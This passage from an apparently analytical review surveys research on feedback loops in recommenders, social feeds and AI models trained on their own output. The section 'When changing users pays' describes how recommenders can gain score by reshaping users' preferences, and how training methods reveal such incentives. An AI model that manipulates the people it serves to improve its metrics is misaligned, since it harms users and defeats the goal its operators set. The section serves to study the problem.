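Two later studies used records of real purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people and simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. Simulated shoppers chose from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The study measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a person buys every product in their history equally often and approaches 1 if one product accounts for nearly all their purchases.

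At the end of the two years, shoppers who relied more on recommendations spread their purchases more evenly across products. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. For most recommenders, though, sales across the whole store became more concentrated on popular products, so each shopper could buy a more even mix while different shoppers' purchases overlapped more.

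*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) then revised this reading by following the simulations month by month. It used a smaller Amazon sample and added listening histories from the music service Last.fm. At every adoption rate, individual purchases and listening became less even over time. Higher adoption gave people a more even starting point but did not prevent the decline, so the paper calls the earlier gain in diversity illusory.

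That revision probably goes too far. The simulated adoption rates include zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, and the recommender cannot have caused a decline that occurs there. Some of that decline may come from how the simulated shoppers choose on their own, since 40% of the products they consider are their past favourites and another 40% are bestsellers. The measure itself, the Gini coefficient, may account for more of the decline. Suppose someone buys coffee every month along with one product they have never bought before. After the first month, their Gini coefficient is 0. After two years, they have bought coffee 24 times and 24 other products once each, which gives 0.46, although their habits have not changed. The coefficient also ignores how many different things a person buys, so someone who plays only two artists equally often gets a perfect score for diversity.

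The findings on concentration are firmer. Barlacchi and colleagues found that consumption became more concentrated over time in both datasets, but at a slowing rate, which suggests that concentration levels off rather than growing unchecked. On the Amazon data, the store-wide Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when no one used a recommender called SpectralCF to 0.95 when everyone did. But adoption made little difference on Last.fm, where the catalogue is larger and listeners overlap less.

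Recommenders can make users more alike or less alike. In the 2025 simulations, Barlacchi and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of shoppers' histories. Full adoption raised this overlap by 110% with a recommender called LightGCN and lowered it by 33% with one called NeuMF. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products, so sales of everything else stopped. NeuMF recommended a wide range of products and was the most accurate recommender tested, so accuracy and variety need not conflict.

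The 2026 data support the same explanation. In tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF recommended only 1.7% of the Amazon catalogue, about 25 products. DCN-V2 and BPR covered less than 8%, while the other five recommenders each covered at least 39%. The three with the narrowest coverage were the ones that concentrated sales most sharply and more than doubled the similarity between shoppers. A system that offers everyone the same 25 products will make their shopping more alike whether or not it retrains, so narrow recommendations may cause much of the effect that these studies attribute to the feedback loop.

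### Experiments with people and bots

Simulations cannot settle how real people respond. The most direct evidence comes from *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports four experiments with 8,883 participants in total on a site built to resemble YouTube. The experiments tested two popular ideas about video recommendations: filter bubbles, in which the system keeps offering material similar to what the viewer has already watched, and rabbit holes, in which it offers steadily more extreme material.

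The first three experiments examined filter bubbles. Participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. For half of them, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The others got two from each side. The recommendations came from YouTube's own network, but the researchers made the slanted version more one-sided than YouTube's actual recommendations. Participants answered questions about their political views a week before and again right after.

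The slant changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowering it by 12 among conservatives. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points either way. The slant hardly changed their opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

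The null result is reasonably informative because the three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. They also found larger shifts among moderates that depended on whether the first video was liberal or conservative. The videos could therefore persuade people, but the slant of the later recommendations added little.

For the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues created sequences of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so, and assigned participants to watch them. This was a stronger treatment than YouTube would give, since the recommendations they had collected from the site did not grow more extreme. On average, YouTube recommended slightly more moderate videos after extreme ones. But they also describe work by Haroon and colleagues in which automated accounts that followed YouTube's recommendations received slightly more extreme videos as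 they went on. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found only minimal changes in attitudes.

Automated accounts can isolate the system's half of the loop, because a bot has no tastes to change. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi and colleagues created more than 150 Google accounts and had each one watch videos from a real person's history, for half as long as that person did. According to Liu and colleagues, the study showed that YouTube's recommendations quickly "forget" an extremist history once the account switches to moderate videos. If so, there was little hysteresis on the system's side, and viewers who wanted to move away from extremist videos could do so easily. The experiment could not measure how many real viewers with such a history would want to switch. YouTube also changes its system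 often, so this is evidence about the site as it was a few years ago.

These results do not rule out slow effects. The sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for persuasion research, where Liu and colleagues found a typical exposure of under two minutes, but short compared with years of daily viewing. Suppose one session shifts an attitude by 0.01, too little for these experiments to detect, and the person watches every day. If half of the accumulated shift fades each day, the total levels off at 0.02, which is trivial. If only 1% fades, it levels off at 1, the full width of the scale. Participants answered the final questions immediately after watching, so the results cannot distinguish between these cases.

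The experimental site also did not retrain on its visitors, so the experiments tested one part of the loop rather than the whole loop running for months. Liu and colleagues caution that a small group of susceptible people could react strongly without moving the average, that other topics might behave differently, and that YouTube's earlier algorithms might have been worse. The worst harm any of these experiments measured was a shift of a few hundredths on an attitude scale. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise viewers in general. It is much weaker evidence about heavy users over several years, or about public debate, where users also influence one another.

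### When changing users pays

The changes in users described so far are side effects, but they become more troubling if they improve the system's score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. A news site that shows inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and keep those with extreme views. Its recommender's predictions will then look more accurate, although the recommender has learned nothing.

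An incentive is "present" if some behaviour would raise the system's score, "revealed" if the training method would lead the system to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and data, and "pursued" if the system actually does it. An incentive can be present for years without affecting the system's behaviour because the training method optimises only for the next click. A change that seems purely technical can then reveal it.

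Krueger and colleagues used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. A simple program trained only on its immediate reward learned not to cooperate, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate collected more points over time, so the method kept and copied them. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating, although the researchers had not changed the reward and each copy still learned only from its immediate reward.

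The same thing happened on a simulated news site, where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic and affected whether they came back. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training. Among systems with an accuracy above 60%, it also changed readers' interests faster and further, but below that level it changed them less. As in the model by Jiang and colleagues, the readers changed because the researchers had built them to, so the experiment provides evidence about training methods but not about real readers.

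Still, companies may apply this kind of selection without using population-based training. A firm might try several versions of its recommender for a month and keep the one with the most engagement in the final week. Even if each version only predicts the next click, the trial favours the one that left its users most inclined to keep clicking. After many rounds, the surviving version could be good at changing people even though no engineer asked for this.

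Whether such a recommender is an agent depends on why it chooses the items it shows. A click predictor that changes tastes by accident is not an agent with respect to those tastes, because the change plays no part in how it ranks items. A system trained to maximise viewing over many months comes closer to being one. A practical test is to remove the benefit of changing users and see whether the behaviour stops. Krueger and colleagues did roughly this by rotating the copies through separate environments, so that a different copy collected the reward for each act of cooperation. In the game, cooperation fell nearly to its ordinary level, which suggests that the later reward had been producing it. In the news simulation, rotation did not work well, and the question remains open.

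A recommender that met this test would be pursuing a goal of its own in a limited sense, so it would fail one of the four readings of "without agents" given earlier. It could still fit the main reading, because it could steer people towards more predictable tastes without intending the combined effect on society. The company is harder to excuse because it can test its own system this way, which outsiders cannot easily do. Regulators therefore deal with the company, as the European Union has in its findings against TikTok, whether or not the software counts as an agent.

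## Ranking, posting and following on social platforms

On a social platform, the people who read the recommended posts also write them. Ranking software selects which posts they see, and they respond with likes, comments and shares. Writers learn from these responses what to post, readers find new accounts to follow through them, and the software uses them as data for the next ranking. Because this loop involves a whole population, it could change what everyone reads even if it barely narrowed any one person's interests.

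### Popularity in parallel worlds

A hit song may be popular because it is good, or because people saw that it was popular. Nobody can tell which from a single history of the charts, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, created several histories. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly visitors from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly assigned to separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each of two experiments had eight worlds of about 700 people, and every song started with no downloads.

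In the first experiment, the site arranged the songs in a grid in random order, which made the download counts easy to overlook. In the second, it listed them from most to least downloaded. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that participants who saw the grid had about a 20% chance of trying the most popular song and a 7% chance of trying one of average popularity. With the sorted list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

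The Gini coefficient, used earlier for purchases, is 0 here if every song gets the same number of downloads. In the second experiment it was 0.19 among people who saw no counts. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds with the grid and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those with the sorted list, so every sorted world was more unequal than every unsorted one. Sorting a list by popularity is about the simplest ranking algorithm there is, and it made the loop considerably stronger. The two experiments ran one after the other with somewhat different people (36% of participants in the first were female, and 74% in the second), but this probably explains little of the gap, because Salganik and Watts found a similar level of inequality when they repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people, most of them aged 35 or over.

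Popularity also became harder to predict. The song "Lockdown" by 52Metro came first in one world and 40th in another, according to Bit by Bit's *Create zero variable cost data*, Salganik's own account of the project. Someone who knew only the first of these worlds would naturally have concluded that "Lockdown" was the best song. The best songs, as measured by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

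However, inequality levelled off in both experiments, and Salganik and Watts saw no sign that more time would have changed the result. If one song had taken every download, the coefficient would have been 0.98. Having to listen to a song before downloading it probably limited the feedback. The counts strongly influenced which songs people tried but had much less effect on whether they then downloaded them. In the second experiment, 40% of listens led to a download among people who saw the counts, compared with 38% among those who did not.

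This brake can be slow. A follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, inverted the popularity chart. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. The brake may be weaker for political posts, because a listener knows within a minute whether she likes a song, but a reader can't tell whether a claim about a politician is true just by reading it.

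### A simulated platform with 500 users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform where users could repost and follow accounts, neither of which was possible in Music Lab. They took the age, income, religion, party and other traits of 500 users from a survey of American voters, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, decide what each user would do. At each of 10,000 steps, one randomly chosen user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone, so each user had about 20 turns. The user's feed had ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five from accounts they didn't.

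Larooij and Törnberg ran the simulation five times and found three problems that critics often attribute to real platforms:

- Users mostly followed members of their own party. The segregation index, which runs from −1 (all links stay within a group) to 1 (all links cross between groups), averaged −0.84. That corresponds to about 92% of links staying within a group.
- A few users got most of the attention. The Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts.
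- More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09.

The last finding is weak. A correlation of 0.11 means partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01.

They then tried six changes that other researchers had proposed as remedies. The table gives averages over five runs.

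| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Reposts of the most-reposted post | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | – |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | 57 | Much less inequality, no less segregation, more influence for partisan users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | Somewhat less inequality |
| Favour posts from the other side | 188 | 181 | Very little |
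| Favour posts that score highly for empathy and reasoning | 168 | 180 | Slightly less segregation, much less advantage for partisan users, slightly more inequality |
| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | 169 | More following and reposting, but a similar network |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Very little |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". That is hard to reconcile with their original feed, which included five posts from strangers chosen because they had already attracted many reposts. Choosing posts this way is a recommendation algorithm that optimises for engagement, though a far simpler one than commercial platforms use.

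The chronological version tests their claim better and supports only part of it. Showing strangers' posts chronologically cut the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51 and for reposts from 0.94 to 0.73. Much of the inequality in the original version therefore came from a loop in which popular posts got more exposure and became more popular. Segregation did not fall, so that loop probably did not cause it.

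Larooij and Törnberg attribute the segregation to a different loop, in which people repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts through these reposts, and the network grows along partisan lines. This is plausible, but the network would segregate without any feedback if the simulated users preferred to follow people who shared their politics. A run without reposting could distinguish the two explanations, but none of the six changes removed reposting.

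The remedies may also look weaker than they are, because the four changes to the ranking affected only the five posts from strangers, which made up half of the feed. Larooij and Törnberg nevertheless regard their results as upper bounds because they applied each change in an extreme form. The empathy ranking improved the segregation index from −0.84 to −0.74, although one of the five unaltered runs also scored −0.74.

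A language model told to act as a Republican or a Democrat may also be more predictable than a real partisan. Two other models produced the same broad patterns, but this is only modestly reassuring because all three probably learned about partisans from similar text. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point for further work.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) uses a simpler model to study the order in which a network and its users' opinions change. Each of the 500 users has an opinion between −1 and 1 and ignores posts that differ from it by 0.45 or more. For example, a user at 0.1 who reads posts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 ignores the last one and moves towards the average of the other two, which is 0.4. Users sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and instead follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

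When the recommender picked posts close to a user's existing opinion, the network tended to separate into like-minded groups before opinions moved apart. Polarisation across the population came later but was eventually more intense. When the recommender suggested accounts with similar connections, opinions usually diverged first. Zhao and colleagues built unfollowing into the model, so the eventual separation is not surprising. The order of the changes matters more, because a study that measured only opinions for a few weeks could find no effect while the network was already changing.

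### How likes teach people to express outrage

People also learn what to write from the response they get, whereas the models so far treat what they write as a fixed habit or a report of their opinions. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a program on 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish someone. They then tested whether likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day predicted more outrage the next, allowing for how much the person usually tweeted and their outrage in the past week.

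Twitter users expressed slightly more outrage after their outrage drew more likes and shares than usual. Brady and colleagues' model predicted that a user who normally got five likes and shares per tweet, but got ten for expressing outrage, would express 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, which suggests that they had already learned what their followers liked. News could explain part of the link, since a scandal that lasts two days would bring more likes on the first and more outrage on the second. However, the results were similar when the researchers accounted for events on particular days, and two experiments with 240 people also supported the claim that rewards increase outrage.

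On a rough estimate from these figures, if 10% more outrage brings a user 10% more likes and shares, the next day's outrage would rise by 0.2% to 0.3%. That is a gain of 0.02 to 0.03, far too low for runaway growth. Brady and colleagues argue that a small effect can build up over time. But on this estimate, outrage would grow by 3% every day only if the rewards doubled every day, from five likes to more than 5,000 in ten days.

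This estimate covers only one person's response to their own likes, but people also copy each other. Brady and colleagues found that users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and were less sensitive to likes. The response to an outraged post therefore encourages or discourages its author, while other users learn from the post what is normal. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that readers tend to overestimate how outraged a post's author is, especially if they spend a lot of time learning about politics on social media. This made hostility seem more normal than it was. If people then match the level of anger they think they see, expressed outrage could keep growing even when nobody has become angrier.

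A platform can strengthen all of this by showing outraged posts to more people. The British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future* quotes Molly Crockett, the senior researcher on the Twitter study, calling the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". The study does not quite establish this, because it measured how users responded to likes and shares, not how outrage affected a post's ranking.

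### Facebook's ranking change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family. The ranking gave more weight to posts predicted to attract comments and shares. The company said it aimed to improve people's wellbeing, and it was also worried that users were commenting and posting less.

The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) published internal writing by Facebook employees. The company's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts now did better. Some European parties told the company they had shifted towards more negative messages. Staff proposed giving less weight to posts that were predicted to be reshared. Facebook did this for political and health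 content, but according to the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change if it meant fewer interactions. Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of division.

These documents are good evidence of what staff believed and told their managers, but weaker evidence of how much the change affected politics. There was no comparable Facebook without the change, and politics was growing more hostile in several countries anyway. The parties' account is still informative because they could see which of their own posts were spreading.

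The episode also shows that a loop's harm can go from unforeseen to known while its structure stays the same. Nobody appears to have intended to make politics angrier, so in 2018 the case fits the main reading of "without agents" fairly well. It fits less well after staff reported the problem and proposed a remedy, because the company was then choosing how much of the loop to keep.

### Experiments with real feeds

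Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, found that these users used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political posts, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little effect on politics.

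Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, complicated this conclusion by testing the change in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so some participants had to switch the algorithm on, some had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

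Switching the algorithm on moved political views to the right. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable on every count, compared with 20% of those who did not. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on these views, and neither switch affected people's party or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other.

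Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by what happened to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts (17%, against 15% in the chronological feed) and more posts by political activists, but far fewer from news organisations. People who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. People who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts, so many of those accounts still appeared in their feeds.

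If this explanation is right, the feed shows hysteresis, because removing the ranking does not undo its effect. But the experiment did not test this directly, which would have required switching the algorithm on for a few weeks and then off again for the same people. The data on followed accounts came from only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed. These people had also chosen a feed that was not X's default, so they may have been unusual in ways the survey did not capture, such as wanting more control. Gauthier and colleagues found much the same result after adjusting for age, education, ethnicity and other recorded differences, but they acknowledge that unrecorded differences could still explain part of the asymmetry.

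The experiment confirms two steps of a loop. The ranking changed whom people followed, and those follows changed what they saw later, even in a feed without ranking. The experiment did not measure whether the newly followed accounts led to further changes in following or posting, so it gives no estimate of the loop's gain.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts Twitter's ranking selected for users with those a chronological feed would have shown them. The ranking favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other party. Users said these made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. It seems people can keep rewarding posts they would rather not see, because the system counts their reactions and not their considered opinions.

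*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in their feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about two points colder.

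These results are compatible with the null findings from 2020. Facebook and Instagram users had typically lived with a ranked feed for years, so the Meta study tested the effect of switching the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from that either. A chronological feed also changes many things at once, and their effects can cancel out. On Facebook it showed people less uncivil content but more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only one thing. The results also depend on the outcome measured, since seven weeks may be long enough to change someone's view of a current criminal investigation but too short to change their party. X in 2023 also had different users, content and owners from Facebook in 2020.

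The measured effects are small for each person. A shift of a few percentage points could matter in a close election if it carried over to voting, but the X experiment did not measure votes. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study of people who deactivated Facebook during the 2020 election. It found fewer self-reported votes for Trump on balance, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. None of these effects resembles a system failure. The mob violence that has followed some online rumours is far worse, but it depends on false alarms that spread within hours rather than on a slow drift in attitudes.

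### What an experiment on individuals can miss

All these feed experiments changed what some people saw and left the rest of the platform unchanged. This seriously limits their use for studying a feedback loop that involves everyone on the platform. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned to write for the ranked one. If ranking has made politicians angrier, both groups in the experiment read those politicians' angrier posts, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the effect.

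Experiments on scattered individuals could miss most of a ranking's effect if people copy the posts around them. Suppose a new ranking makes a person's posts 2% angrier when only that person gets it, and that people also copy a share g of any change in the posts around them. An experiment on scattered individuals would find only the 2%, because the posts around them would hardly change. If everyone got the new ranking, the loop would multiply the 2% by 1/(1−g), as it did for the recommended song. Posts would become 4% angrier if g were 0.5, and 20% angrier if g were 0.9. An experiment too small to detect a 2% change could therefore miss an effect that would reach 20% across the whole platform. None of the feed experiments measured g.

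An experiment on one candidate can also overestimate how much all candidates would gain from posting insults. One candidate who starts posting insults may win attention from rivals, but if every candidate does so, the total amount of attention stays about the same and none of them gains much. Knowing how each person responds is not enough to predict what people will do together. Salganik and Watts give the example of auctions, where a low starting price can lead to a higher final price, even though individual estate agents value a house more highly when its asking price is high.

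Music Lab avoided this problem by assigning people to separate worlds, but it therefore needed about 700 participants to produce a single data point about a song's popularity, as Salganik notes in Bit by Bit. A social platform would have to give different rankings to entire communities that have little contact with one another, then wait long enough for people to change what they post and whom they follow. It could come close by introducing a new ranking in some countries before others. However, politics and news differ between countries, so the platform would need many countries to distinguish the effect of the ranking from everything else.

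## AI models trained on their own output and on users' approval

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. People use these models to write web pages, which developers then collect to train new models. Each generation therefore learns partly from the output of earlier ones, including their mistakes. Chatbots also learn from their users' approval, much as people on social platforms learn from likes. Users may also believe a chatbot's mistakes and repeat them, which can put those mistakes back into the training data.

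### Machine-written text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on 5.1 million web pages that the archive Common Crawl had collected since 2019. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The researchers estimated how often the detectors wrongly flag human text by using pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

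The 24% probably overstates how much machine-written text a new model learns from. A page counts even if a person wrote it and AI only revised it. AI text is also most common on obscure sites. It appears on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, but on 11.6% of pages in the best-linked group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Developers also don't use everything they find. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) lists developers' precautions as data cleaning, watermarking (hidden patterns that identify machine-written text), policies on synthetic data and, in some cases, "blissful ignorance".

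If a quarter of the training text comes from the previous model and people have freshly written the rest, a mistake by the old model affects only a quarter of the text, so the new model might inherit roughly a quarter of that mistake. The loop then has a gain of 0.25. If each new model also adds mistakes of its own at a steady rate, the loop raises the total to about 1.33 times what each model adds. The gain approaches 1 only if nearly all the text comes from earlier models, as the most alarming experiments assumed.

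### How copies of copies lose variety

Models can degrade when trained on model-generated data, a problem that *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made widely known as model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

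The simplest example uses a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose a program fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people and then generates 100 new heights from it. A second program fits a curve to those, generates another 100, and so on, without anyone using the real heights again. The maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the curve that makes the data most probable, is slightly too narrow on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With n samples, the expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by (n−1)/n each round. For n = 100 the factor is 0.99, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is about 37% of its original value.

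A standard correction removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because random errors in the variance multiply from round to round. In the same way, a quantity that falls by half and then rises by half ends up at 75% of its original size, although its average percentage change was zero. After 100 rounds with the corrected estimate, a typical run keeps only about 36% of the original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at its original level. With the uncorrected estimate, the average is 37% and a typical run keeps about 13%.

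The process is slow when samples are large. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, showed that the number of rounds before the variance vanishes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, the variance would take about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. At one new model a month, that would take more than 80,000 years.

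Rare words disappear much sooner. If each round copies words at random from the last, each occurrence of a word leads to one occurrence in the next round on average. This is a branching ratio of 1, at which every chain of copies eventually ends. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurs 100 times in the original text almost certainly survives ten rounds. A word that occurs ten times has about an 82% chance, and one that occurs once has about 16%. Whether a model retains a subject therefore depends more on the amount of data about that subject than on the total, and a model could lose a minority language or what it knew about an unusual disease long before its ordinary English got worse. Shumailov and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, since rare cases are often relevant to marginalised groups.

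They also tested a real language model, OPT-125m, which was small even then. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models still learned part of the task. Performance worsened only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

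### Keeping the old data

Developers have no obvious reason to delete their human-written text each time they train a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with model-generated data each round to adding the generated data to the old. Their mathematical example is linear regression, in which a program fits a straight line to noisy data and then generates the data used to train the next program.

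If each dataset replaces the last, the squared error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. The loop behaves like the recommended song at a gain of exactly 1, since each model inherits all of its predecessor's error and adds a new one. If the data accumulate instead, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its noise moves the result by 1/i as much, and contributes 1/i² as much to the squared error. The total is then

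1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate.

Experiments gave broadly similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when they replaced earlier data with model output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the variety in human writing survives. With pictures of faces, errors rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

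*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reported that mixing in real data generally does not solve the problem unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can degrade more. This conflicts less with Gerstgrasser and colleagues than it appears to, because it compares a mixed dataset with a purely real one of the same size, whereas they ask whether the error keeps growing. An error that stays at 1.64 times its real-data level is bounded but still worse than the error with real data.

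Much of the dispute is about what counts as collapse. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, unlimited growth in error, and the loss of rare cases. In one study, a measure of error in generated images doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers called this collapse, but in a reply, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including Schaeffer, cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that the catastrophic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers throw away their old data, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

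Later theory mostly supports this more moderate view. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data becomes vanishingly small. It also constructs artificial cases where collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That seems right if only the latest synthetic data survive, but a developer with an archive of human text can train a new model on it. The archive would gradually go out of date, so the developer would still need new human text to cover new events.

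An archive gives less protection when a chatbot searches the web as it answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports a similar collapse when a model retrieves documents it wrote itself. This loop could run much faster because nobody has to train a new model.

So far, the evidence for model collapse comes from mathematics and from models that researchers trained to study it. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, calls the evidence of such effects in released models mixed. Researchers have documented the spread of AI text across the web well, but they have not clearly shown that it has caused a commercial model to collapse.

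### Users who repeat what the model tells them

If a chatbot persuades someone of a falsehood and they repeat it in their own words, later models may train on that text. Labelling machine-written text would not break this loop, because a human wrote the text. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop could entrench false beliefs until new evidence can no longer change them.

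In their mathematical model, N−1 users and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. The users keep taking noisy measurements and tell the AI what they currently believe. The AI combines their beliefs and sends back the result. Each user treats this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then combines these overconfident beliefs and sends the result back to the users.

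The AI gives each user's belief a weight λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight λ₂. A belief travels to the AI and then back to N−1 people, so the gain for one round trip is

(N−1)·λ₁·λ₂

If the gain is at most 1, everyone eventually arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, false confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group settles on a wrong value. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 are enough to bring the gain to 1.

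The "some other value" may be very close to the truth, which makes the result less alarming. With 100 users and a gain of 1.1, the equations give a typical final error of only about 2% of the error in a single measurement. The users' early mistakes are independent, so they largely cancel before the group's opinion becomes fixed. If the users shared a misconception, their mistakes would not cancel this way. The group also becomes too certain to adjust if the right answer later changes, which seems a more serious problem than the small error.

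Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 people, gave them opinions from an online debating forum, and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority that could see all their beliefs. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulations show how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is.

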